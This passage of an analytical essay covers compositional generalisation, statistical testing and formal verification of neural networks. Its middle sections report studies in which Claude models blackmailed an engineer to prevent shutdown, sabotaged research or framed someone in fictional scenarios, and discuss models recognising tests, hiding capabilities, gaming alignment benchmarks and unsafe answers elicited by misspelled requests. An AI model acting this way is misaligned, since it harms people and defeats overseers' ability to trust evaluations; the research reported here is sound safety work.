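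When a new rule joined a familiar left-hand side to a familiar right-hand side that had never occurred with it, the network scored 95%, about as well as on rules it was trained on. But when a new rule changed a property that all the training rules shared, such as the position of the function word, accuracy fell to between 13% and 45% in most cases. For example, every colour word in training had stood for exactly one circle. Given examples that together imply "dax" means blue followed by yellow, the network reproduced every example correctly but still answered the query "dax" with a single circle.

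Another of their experiments shows that these failures aren't due to unfamiliar rules, because it uses two rules of a kind common in training. One, f, swaps what stands on either side of it, and the other, g, keeps the order. In a language where f takes precedence over g, the right answer for "blue f red g green f pink" is pink red green blue, because the two f's move pink to the front and blue to the end, while g keeps red before green. If a third f replaced g, the answer would be pink green red blue, a complete reversal.

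The network answered every phrase with three f's correctly. It got no phrases of the pattern f, g, f right, and in 80.5% of cases it gave the answer that three f's would have produced. But when Willkomm and colleagues posed the inner part of each phrase and the outer step as separate queries, with the same examples, the network got both right 98.8% of the time. When they swapped f and g, it got both parts right every time but the whole phrase right in only 2.6% of cases.

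This network handles one structure but not its variant, which is close to the gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. The result should also worry anyone who hopes to certify a network piece by piece. If errors on the parts were independent and combining the parts added no errors, a network that got both parts right 98.8% of the time should get the whole right about as often, but its measured accuracy on the whole was zero.

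Willkomm and colleagues' results qualify one of Goodale and Mascarenhas's findings. Goodale and Mascarenhas saw accuracy decline gradually as the number of repetitions rose from two to eight, but Willkomm and colleagues measured more than 93% accuracy at every rule length in that range. Different queries probably explain the gap. Willkomm and colleagues applied a single rule to single colours, whereas Goodale and Mascarenhas changed "thrice" inside phrases that could contain other rules, so a higher number also made the whole answer longer. The network handles long answers poorly and almost never produces more than eight circles.

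### Scale and coverage

Lake and Baroni's network has about 1.4 million weights, which is tiny by current standards, so perhaps a larger one would do better. Willkomm and colleagues tried larger networks on the original test, without widening the range of languages in the training. Increasing the layer width from 32 units to 128 raised accuracy from 22% to 93%, but doubling the width again added only two percentage points.

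Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, varied both the size of the network and the range of tasks it was trained on. They defined each artificial task by a small "teacher" network. To get the teacher's weights, they picked a few modules, each a table of weights, from a larger stock, multiplied each by a strength between 0.5 and 1, and added them up. A second network, the student, received a description of the task and an input, and had to reproduce the teacher's output. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, even before counting the different strengths.

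The student was a plain multilayer network with no special machinery for composition. After training on enough of the combinations, it generalised to the ones held back. R² is the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the student's outputs account for, where 1 is perfect. With 16 modules combined up to three at a time, R² on the held-back tasks was between 0.95 and 1.00, whether the description listed the modules directly, put them into words or only gave examples of the task. The number of tasks needed for training grew much more slowly than the total number of tasks.

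Redhardt and colleagues also prove that there is a network that can approximate all the tasks in such a family to a given accuracy, with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. If a network memorised each task separately, the number of units it needed would grow exponentially with the number of modules the tasks combined. This may explain why larger networks did not memorise, since training tends to favour simple solutions. But the theorem does not show that training will find the right weights, which Redhardt and colleagues leave as an open question.

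The training tasks must also include every module, and no group of modules may occur only with one another. Suppose that, in the toy language of 20 names and 10 verbs, ten of the names occurred in training only with five of the verbs, and the other ten names only with the other five verbs. A network could then get every training sentence right while following any of several rules that give different results when a name is paired with a verb it never occurred with in training. Nothing in the training data would favor the correct rule. Redhardt and colleagues prove a result of this kind for their own tasks, for every kind of student network. They also found that a few very common modules did not hurt performance, but a few rare ones noticeably lowered it.

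This is good evidence that standard networks can generalise compositionally. It contradicts the view that they never will, though Fodor and Pylyshyn did not hold that view. It does not conflict with what Willkomm and colleagues found, because Lake and Baroni's training languages were narrow, with 76.5% of the queries applying at most one function rule. More training on mixed chains would probably fix the failure on the f, g, f pattern. Willkomm and colleagues suspect it might only move the failure to a longer chain, and they propose their tests as a way to find out.

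A network can also represent parts in an orderly way but fail on new combinations of them. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that orderly representations may form only for combinations a network has encountered. It gives the example of word2vec, an early language model that stores one vector for each word in a table. After training, the vectors of related words show regular patterns, but nothing in the table requires them to, and a word missing from the table has no vector. A network that treated combinations of words and roles this way would look compositional to anyone who examined only familiar sentences.

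### From language to grids

The best direct comparison between this kind of training and large language models is *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which uses puzzles made from coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. In each puzzle, three features of an object determine what happens to it. For example, objects of a certain shape might rotate, those of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and those with a certain neighbour might grow to the left. The examples in each puzzle show each change alone and each pair of changes together. The task is to predict what happens to an object that has all three features.

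Among general-purpose language models, OpenAI's o3-mini solved 0.53% of the puzzles, GPT-4o 0.99% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.66%. A network with 5.7 million weights, trained by Lake and Baroni's method on puzzles of this type, solved 78.26%, although its training had not included the three-way combinations in the test. When the examples showed the same three-way combination as the question, o3-mini solved 64%, so drawing the result was not its only difficulty. In more than 30% of its errors on the harder version, it applied one change and left out the other two.

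The small network also relied on the pairs. Without them, its average accuracy over four versions of the dataset fell from 87% to 21%. It could add a third change to two it had seen together, but it was poor at combining three changes it had only seen separately.

All three language models are now obsolete, and their successors score far higher on similar puzzles. Compositional-ARC takes its format from ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two untrained people solved each task in the second benchmark, ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the series, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. All three scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to explore an unfamiliar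 environment and work out its goal, they scored between 97.7% and 100%.

ARC-AGI does not isolate the ability to combine known changes as carefully as Compositional-ARC does, so their scores are not directly comparable. But many ARC-AGI puzzles require several rules at once, and it would be surprising if a model that solves 95% of them still failed on nearly every three-way combination of simple movements. The low scores of o3-mini and GPT-4o are no longer a fair summary of what language models can do.

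The scores also depend on the harness, the software around the network that decides what text it receives and what happens to its output. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scores 62.7% with a standard harness, which lets it carry notes from one step to the next. With a harness that also preserves its reasoning between requests, it scores 99.9% at a lower reasoning-effort setting. A claim that "the model" is systematic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the harness.

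Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, think that much of the composition should happen in the harness. In their view, language models can solve superhuman tasks but are still unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They trained an open model with 30 billion weights on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short tasks than with one, but it improved less on the long ones. The most successful harness kept the long text outside the model's input. The model wrote a program that cut the text into pieces and passed each piece to a fresh call of a language model, so that every call received an input of a familiar size.

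The program is an explicit symbolic structure that applies the same steps to every piece. The part that does the combining is classical in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, and Zhang and colleagues call such harnesses neurosymbolic. The network still has to write a suitable program and handle each piece correctly, and it may fail at either.

### What an average hides

In the toy language, a network that fails on every sentence beginning with "Mary", and on no others, gets 3,800 of the 4,000 sentences right, a score of 95%. A network with 200 errors scattered at random has the same score, but it could fail on any kind of sentence. The first network's failure is easy to describe and perhaps to repair, and a user who never mentions Mary will never see it.

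Willkomm and colleagues found a similar unevenness behind their own 95.2%. The network was right more than 99% of the time on phrases without any function word, but 74% of the time on phrases whose main rule joins two longer strings. Easy types of phrase made up about three quarters of the test and so dominated the average. The same network would score lower for a user whose queries contained more of the hard type.

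Some of the remaining failures follow a predictable pattern. The network's accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-word phrases to 64.5% on eight-word phrases, in step with the rarity of longer phrases in training. On nine-word phrases, one word longer than any in training, it was 16.3%. Redhardt and colleagues' networks also did worst on tasks built from rare modules. An engineer who knows what the training data contain can at least guess where a network is weak.

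Other failures would have been hard to foresee. Nothing in the design of Lake and Baroni's training singles out yellow, and both f and g were rules of a familiar kind. Researchers found these weaknesses only by trying many variants. Large language models have similar weaknesses. Griffiths and colleagues note that changing the capitalisation or tone of a dangerous request, or misspelling a word in it, can lead a model to give an unsafe answer. Such cases matter particularly for safety training, which needs to carry over to requests that developers did not anticipate.

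Even the predictable failures can be predicted only by someone who knows the training distribution. A short program generated Lake and Baroni's languages, so anyone can count how often each length and rule occurred. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks for the same reason. As they point out, the process that generates real-world data is mostly unknown, so we also don't know which combinations the training data would have to cover.

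## What can tests on some inputs show about the rest?

A test shows how a network handled the inputs it was given. Anyone who draws conclusions about other inputs assumes that they are like the tested ones in some relevant way. Systematicity is one such assumption, and in the toy language of 20 names and 10 verbs, we can count how many tests it saves.

Suppose the network's answer about who acts depends only on the first name, its answer about the action only on the verb, and its answer about who is acted on only on the second name. Then 50 facts describe everything the network does, namely its responses to each of 20 names in first place, each of 10 verbs, and each of 20 names in last place. One rule combines these responses into answers for all 4,000 sentences. Each test sentence reveals three of the facts, so 20 sentences are enough if every name appears once in each position and every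 verb appears twice. If the supposition is true, getting those 20 sentences right proves that the network gets all 4,000 right.

Without the supposition, 20 right answers are compatible with any pattern of success and failure on the other 3,980 sentences. A tester might instead make the weaker assumption that every fault comes from two particular words in particular positions. If a network fails on one sentence because of "Mary hates", for example, it will fail whoever Mary hates. The tester then needs 400 sentences, chosen so that every possible pair of words in any two positions appears at least once.

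| What the tester assumes | Sentences to test |
|---|---|
| Each word contributes separately | 20 |
| Every fault comes from a pair of words | 400 |
| "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are both right or both wrong, and likewise for all such pairs | 2,100 |
| Nothing | 4,000 |

Testers of ordinary software routinely rely on assumptions like these. A programmer tries an addition routine on only a few numbers because the code visibly applies the same steps to all the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection matters here because connectionist architecture doesn't itself support any of the assumptions in the table, so the tester has to find support elsewhere. The assumptions can also fail badly. For example, Willkomm and colleagues' network answered correctly for both parts of certain phrases but almost never for the whole phrases.

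### What a random sample shows

A tester can use random sampling to learn about untested inputs without assuming that the network is systematic. Suppose the tester draws 300 sentences at random, with all 4,000 equally likely on each draw, and the network gets every one right. If it failed on 1% of sentences, the chance of 300 right answers would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The confidence level describes how reliable the method is. A network that fails on 1% of sentences or more would get all 300 right at most about one time in twenty.

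One per cent of the 4,000 sentences is 40, and those could be the 40 that begin with "Mary hates" or "Mary fears". More tests lower the bound, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. But to rule out even a single failing sentence with 95% confidence, the tester would need about 12,000 random draws, whereas testing every sentence once would take only 4,000 tests.

The bound does not depend on the size of the language, which makes sampling useful for large systems. Three hundred tests without a failure also give a bound of about 1% for the 64 billion inputs formed by joining three sentences, but that still allows about 640 million failures.

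Knowing something about the pattern of failures makes the same sample much more informative. If every fault comes from a particular pair of words, each fault makes the network fail on at least 10 sentences, because two names can occur with any of 10 verbs. A network with any fault therefore fails on at least 0.25% of sentences, and 1,200 clean random tests give 95% confidence that it has none. If sentences can fail individually, the same tests give 95% confidence only that no more than about 10 sentences fail.

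The bound also holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. If half of a user's sentences are about whom Mary hates or fears, the network that fails on those 40 sentences will give that user wrong answers half the time. A weaker bound holds if the difference between testing and use can be limited. If no sentence is more than five times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most five times as high, so a bound of 1% becomes 5%. No such limit applies when people search for inputs that make the system fail, since they may send only those inputs.

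An engineer also can't use the same sample for both training and testing. Suppose the network fails on three of the 300 sentences, and the engineer trains it on those three until it passes all 300. The 1% bound doesn't apply to this result, because the sample is no longer random with respect to the new network. The engineer needs to test the new network on 300 fresh sentences.

### Testing for systematicity

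All of these tests require someone to know the right answers. That is easy in the toy language but often difficult elsewhere, a difficulty software testers call the oracle problem. Manino describes it as a paradox in *A Tale of Two Oracles* (slides from a 2023 talk): anyone who had a source of right answers for every possible input would not need the network.

Metamorphic testing avoids the problem by checking whether a system's outputs for related inputs stand in a required relation, called a metamorphic relation. In the toy language, for example, exchanging the two names in a sentence must exchange the agent and the patient in the answer. A computer can check this without the correct answer for either sentence. The relation is precise enough to serve as a specification too, but like the specification for pairs of sentences, it does not establish that the answers are correct.

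Most of the relations that researchers had tried on language systems before 2022 were forms of robustness. They required the output to stay the same after a typing error, for example, or after a synonym replaced a word. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, wanted a relation closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind. Their "pairwise systematicity" works in three steps:

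1. Take two inputs and note how the network's outputs for them compare.
2. Make the same change to both inputs.
3. Check that the new outputs compare in the way the change should produce.

They tried it on a version of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that rates how positive a film review is. If the network rates "A masterpiece four years in the making" above "Light, cute and forgettable", it should still do so when "Thank you" is added to the start of both. The 10,605 reviews give more than 112 million ordered pairs, none of which needs a label. The network failed to keep the order in 4.5% of cases when the added text was "Here is my review:" and in 10% when it was "My friends were happy, though."

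These percentages are hard to interpret as error rates. The word "though" contrasts with a bad review but not with a good one, so a careful reader might also change the order of two reviews after reading it. The 112 million comparisons reuse the network's scores for the same 10,605 reviews, so they are not independent tests. Consistency also did not indicate correctness. A review that called a director "surprisingly brilliant" was involved in no violations, although the network consistently classified it as negative.

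To test compositionality, Manino and colleagues examined the internal activity of a second version of RoBERTa, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "There was no fruit" implies "There was no apple", whereas "There was an apple" implies "There was a fruit". The correct answer depends on which of the two words is more general and whether the surrounding sentence preserves or reverses the direction of the inference. A simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity identified whether the first word was the more general one with 98.8% accuracy. If the network combined this information properly with the sentence, a stronger internal signal should have raised or lowered its final score as the sentence required. The score did not change as required in 40.6% of about 9 million comparisons, compared with about half if the network were guessing. The failure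 rate was 31.2% for sentences that preserve the direction and 51.9% for those that reverse it.

This result also overstates the number of mistakes. The test compares the order of two scores, so it can record a violation even when the network classifies both inferences correctly, if one score is slightly higher than the required order allows. But the failure rate for sentences like "There was no fruit" was no better than chance, even though the information about the words was available inside the network.

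Transitivity gave the worst results. If a network classifies A and B as synonyms, and B and C as synonyms, it should classify A and C as synonyms too. A network trained to recognise relations between words broke this rule in 61% to 81% of cases, depending on the language. Human judgements would sometimes break it too, since "difficult" and "hard" are synonyms, and so are "hard" and "firm", but "difficult" and "firm" are not. The network's failures with more general and more specific terms are harder to excuse. If every poodle is a dog and every dog is an animal, then every poodle is an animal, but the network broke this rule in 61% to 74% of cases.

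Consistency scores also need a baseline. Manino's slides report an experiment with two ways of making the same claim, such as "Pumpkin is a type of vegetable" and "We know that pumpkin belongs to the set of vegetable". The experiment tested whether networks kept pairs of such claims in the same order when the wording changed. Networks trained to recognise real relations between the words, including one that reached 100% accuracy in training, did so 86% to 88% of the time. A network trained on random labels still did so 64% of the time. A network can therefore score 64% without learning anything useful, so that score alone does not show even a moderate degree of systematicity.

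RoBERTa is seven years old and its scores are out of date, but the method does not depend on the model. Testers can also apply it to how today's language models behave in conversations and tasks. Researchers at Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. They gave it a fictional scenario in which an AI has an opportunity to sabotage research, and varied the AI's name. The name should make no difference to whether sabotage is acceptable, but *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model behaved much better when the AI was called Claude than when it had a random name.

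A related gap appeared in answers to questions about values. A model trained on documents about how Claude should behave answered "What does Claude think?" differently from "What do you think?", although it was supposed to be Claude. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later and much better-behaved model.

### Does good behaviour carry over?

Developers of language models want guarantees about conduct more than about grammar, such as a guarantee that a model will never blackmail anyone. Kutasov and colleagues studied three kinds of misconduct in fictional scenarios: blackmailing an engineer to prevent the model's shutdown, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. Their results show how differently two models that did equally well on the same tests can behave outside them.

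Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues first trained it on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an assistant declined to do wrong, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3%, and a training set almost three times as large brought it to about 1%. However, training directly on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations.

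The training that carried over was less like the test. In the "difficult advice" data used by Kutasov and colleagues, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never tempted. A model trained on about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data did as well on the test as one trained on 85 million tokens of material resembling the test, and it did better in the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate of misbehaviour rose to 19%.

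In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. Neither the documents nor the stories were about the test scenarios, but training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic also has evidence from models it released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test and almost never blackmailed anyone when tested. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. The engineer who retrains a network on the three sentences it failed and then repeats the same 300 tests makes the same mistake.

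Their explanation for the original failures also resembles the findings on compositional generalization. Anthropic did nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training in ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model used tools, such as a program for sending email. Its training had included both refusals and tools, but rarely together, which is the kind of gap that hurt Redhardt and colleagues' networks. Kutasov and colleagues then added tool descriptions to the safety-training chats. The tools were useless for the tasks in those chats, yet the model improved faster on the misconduct tests.

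What a model learns from examples of good behaviour can also depend on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about a Model Spec, a developer's description of intended behaviour, before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on the Spec in the earlier documents. A tester who used only cases close to that shared training might well see no difference between the models.

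In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues showed that some training carries over to new situations, but not that most of it does. Their finding is compatible with the more recent experience Jack Lindsey describes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), an account of the work of Anthropic's interpretability team. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently affect only a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues also say that they do not fully understand why their methods work. Without that understanding, a developer can't tell in advance which new training method will carry over, and has to test each one on situations that played no part in its design.

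That makes the choice of test especially important when AI systems do the training. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for 10 categories of alignment failure, and they improved in all 10. A higher score on a benchmark that guided training is good evidence about that benchmark but weaker evidence about anything else. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) similarly objects that it is hard to tell whether training merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies publish.

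### A risk assessment built on tests

Anthropic has to draw conclusions about untested situations when it decides how dangerous its own models are. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, partly on the basis of the company's alignment assessment. For hidden misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, the report makes the more cautious claim that the expected harm is low.

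The distinction makes sense statistically. A varied sample of tests will probably catch a model that misbehaves in a large share of situations, unless the model behaves differently when tested. But the sample can easily miss a model that misbehaves only in rare circumstances, like the network that fails on "Mary hates" and "Mary fears". The report lists the possibility of context-dependent misalignment that is more harmful and harder to find than Anthropic expects.

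It also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This is a particularly bad kind of difference between testing and use. In the toy language, the equivalent would be a small mark on every test sentence and a network that behaved well only when the mark was present. Passed tests would then give no evidence about unmarked sentences, however many there were. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had raised this concern in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR also pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed.

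In October, three METR researchers published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the August report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but made no redactions.

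If a developer can argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, it can avoid the hardest inference, which is from good behaviour in tests to good behaviour in every other situation. The developer still needs to show that the model isn't hiding abilities, and Anthropic's report includes a separate claim that strong hidden capabilities are unlikely. The argument also gets weaker with each new model that can do more than the last.

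### Where the analogy is loose

When alignment training fails to carry over to new situations, the problem resembles a failure of systematicity, but it is not the same. Swapping the names in "John loves Mary" gives "Mary loves John", and because the rule is exact, a program can list all the variants of either sentence. Nobody has a comparable grammar for ethical situations. Blackmailing an engineer and falsifying a colleague's data are both wrong, but neither is a rearrangement of the other's parts, so testers have no list of variants to sample from.

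Fodor and Pylyshyn were also concerned with abilities, but a model that blackmails an engineer may be able to recognise blackmail and explain what is wrong with it. Before the training on difficult advice, the model sometimes wrote in its explanations in the blackmail scenario that its plan could count as blackmail, and it went ahead anyway. The failure there was in the model's disposition to act on a distinction it could already draw.

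Good behaviour may carry over to other inputs without anything like a rule for combining parts. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that training a model on some features of a character can bring out the rest of it. If so, training on advice about a copyright dispute might affect the model's conduct in a blackmail scenario, because both express the same character. Fodor and Pylyshyn's theory doesn't address whether a character's features are linked in this way.

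The test that changed the AI's name comes closest to their examples, because the scenarios differ in one word and everyone can agree that the word should not matter. Other changes should affect the response, as when an assistant that refuses to reveal a password to a stranger may be right to reveal it to the account's owner. A specification of good conduct would have to separate relevant from irrelevant changes across everything a model might read, which is far harder than writing a rule for exchanging two names.

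## Does the lack of explicit symbols make proofs harder?

A proof avoids the uncertainties of testing, but it has to show that the network's calculations always lead to the required output. Those calculations involve thousands or billions of weights, with no explicit symbols for the proof to refer to. Whether this makes networks harder to verify than ordinary programs depends on what makes such proofs hard.

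### How a verifier proves a property

Most networks that verifiers handle are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is active and outputs the sum. Otherwise, it is inactive and outputs zero. For example, ReLU(3) = 3 and ReLU(−2) = 0. Once we fix which units are active, the network reduces to a linear function, which only multiplies by constants and adds. Standard algorithms can quickly find the largest and smallest values of such a function.

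This suggests an exact method. The verifier writes each unit as a choice between two cases. Either its sum is at least 0 and its output equals the sum, or its sum is at most 0 and its output is 0. The verifier then searches for a combination of cases that allows a counterexample. If no combination does, the specification holds. The number of combinations makes this search hard. ACAS Xu is a much-studied set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 units, but that gives 2 to the power of 300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

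Bound propagation avoids most of them. In its simplest form, the verifier computes a range for every unit, layer by layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that a weighted sum is lowest when each input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and each input with a negative weight is at the high end, and highest when the reverse is true. If a unit's sum can't change sign within its range, the unit is stable, and the verifier doesn't need to consider both cases for it.

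When the final range is too wide to settle the question, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one where a chosen unstable unit is active and one where it is inactive, and compute tighter bounds for each. It keeps splitting until it has proved every sub-problem, found a counterexample or run out of time. This method is called branch-and-bound. The program that won the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, uses it on thousands of sub-problems in parallel.

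### Two units that agree

For example, a network might have an input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, that both compute ReLU(x), and an output y = h₁ − h₂. The output is always 0. Interval bounds put h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 1, so they put y between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is sound but too wide to prove that y is 0. The calculation keeps a separate range for each unit and discards the fact that both depend on the same x, so it allows for h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0 at the same time, which can't happen.

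CROWN, a more precise method, bounds each unit by linear expressions in the input. Since x is never negative here, both units equal x, and CROWN gets y = x − x = 0. But if x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, both units are unstable. The most favourable straight lines put each unit between x/2 and (x + 1)/2, which only guarantees that y is between −1/2 and 1/2. Splitting the range at x = 0 completes the proof, because y = x − x = 0 when x is at least 0, and y = 0 − 0 = 0 when x is at most 0.

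Now suppose the network has 20 such pairs, each with its own input between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of the 20 differences. A verifier that splits on the first pair still has to handle the other 19 in both halves, so it ends up with 2^20, or 1,048,576, cases. A verifier that first separates the sum into its 20 differences needs only 40 cases, two for each pair. Someone who notices that the two units in each pair have the same incoming weights, and therefore always the same output, needs no cases, however many pairs there are.

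The network has no symbols, so none of these three proofs refers to any. The proofs take different amounts of computation because they use different facts about the network.

A well-chosen split can save just as much work. *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) discusses a network that finds the larger of two numbers a and b, each between 0 and 1, by computing ReLU(a) + ReLU(b − a). The output never exceeds 1, but interval bounds allow values up to 2, and linear bounds up to 1.5. Halving the range of a or b isn't enough, however often the verifier does it, because the small box around a = b = 1 always contains points where a is larger and points where b is larger. One cut along the line a = b is enough, because the output is a on one side and b on the other. Hjort and Rezine wrote a program that derives such cuts from the bounds on individual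 units. On the ACAS Xu networks, it sometimes needed about a hundredth as many splits as a program that only halves input ranges.

Two networks can compute the same function but differ in how hard they are to verify. For example, a unit that passes on a number x between 0 and 1 is stable. Replacing it with ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x) + 0.5 leaves the output equal to x but introduces two unstable units. Relusplitter, a tool that Ladner and colleagues describe, makes networks harder to verify in this way, turning stable units into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. The two best programs in the 2026 competition settled all 120 problems in the set based on this tool, but the third-best settled only 94. The original and rewritten networks behave identically, so how hard a network is to verify depends on more than how systematically it behaves.

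### What the complexity results rule out

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed the Reluplex verifier, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A method that quickly solved every ReLU verification problem could also be used to solve thousands of other problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a formula makes every clause true. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c".

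Katz and colleagues' proof turns such formulas into networks. Edoardo Manino used the same idea in one set of problems for the 2026 competition. In these networks, each input stands for a variable, half of the network evaluates the formula, and the other half detects inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The network can produce a particular output only if some choice of true and false values satisfies the formula. Four programs correctly solved all 100 of these problems, which had up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case as problems grow, so it doesn't imply that any particular network is hard to verify.

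Many researchers also used to assume the exponential time hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT takes exponential time, not just that it has no fast solution. Under this hypothesis, encodings like Manino's implied that a verifier needs time exponential in the number of hidden units in the worst case. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that a computer had checked the proof, and Anthropic published its own refutation.

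Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis have therefore lost their support. NP-completeness did not rely on it and still holds, and it is still unknown whether NP-complete problems can be solved quickly. The new algorithms don't necessarily make verifiers faster, because they solve 3-SAT, and translating a network's arithmetic into a 3-SAT formula may add so many variables that the gain disappears.

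Transformers are harder to reason about because they can process inputs of different lengths. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied how hard it is to determine whether a transformer accepts at least one input. Checking many specifications reduces to this question. For example, to verify that a transformer accepts a text only if every key in it is immediately followed by a value, one has to show that it accepts no text in which a key is not immediately followed by a value.

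Sälzer and colleagues proved that the question is undecidable for an idealised class of transformers, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every transformer in the class. It becomes decidable if the inputs have a maximum length, or if the transformer computes with a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. But with a fixed number of bits it is still NEXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always answer it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the transformer.

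Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, trace the difficulty to how much a small transformer can express. They studied transformers in which each attention head picks out a single position in the input. Such a transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), although its size grows only polynomially with N. The shortest input it accepts may be about 2^(2^N) symbols long, a number with 309 digits when N = 10. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input, or whether two of them accept the same inputs, is EXPSPACE-complete. Unlike NP-completeness, EXPSPACE-completeness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without any unproved assumption.

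The same questions take only polynomial time for deterministic finite automata, simple machines with an explicit list of states. But Bergsträßer and colleagues point out that these questions are harder for formulas of linear temporal logic too, a symbolic language for describing sequences. Such a formula can be exponentially shorter than the smallest equivalent automaton, and this brevity makes it harder to analyse, even though it consists entirely of symbols.

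These results concern methods that settle every case. A sound verifier that sometimes returns "unknown" can still prove useful things about many transformers, and Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing methods for transformers are all incomplete. A deployed model with a limit on its input length also accepts only finitely many inputs, so a computer could check them all in principle, but not in practice. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 4 × 10³⁷ inputs of just eight tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) therefore argues that practical proofs need input sets with a structure that a verifier can use, such as those generated by a simple grammar.

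### What verifiers can prove today

Verifiers have improved a great deal on networks of moderate size. When researchers first tried to verify ACAS Xu, some properties took days and others never finished. In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a time limit of under two minutes per problem. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The main track also grew, from the 16 sets of problems described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) to 24 in 2026. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, a verifier that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of two researchers.

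The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on six of the sets.

| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Safe turning advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 123 | 0 | 77 |
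| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | One answer throughout a region around a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | Small pixel changes don't alter the answer | 0 | 36 | 9 |

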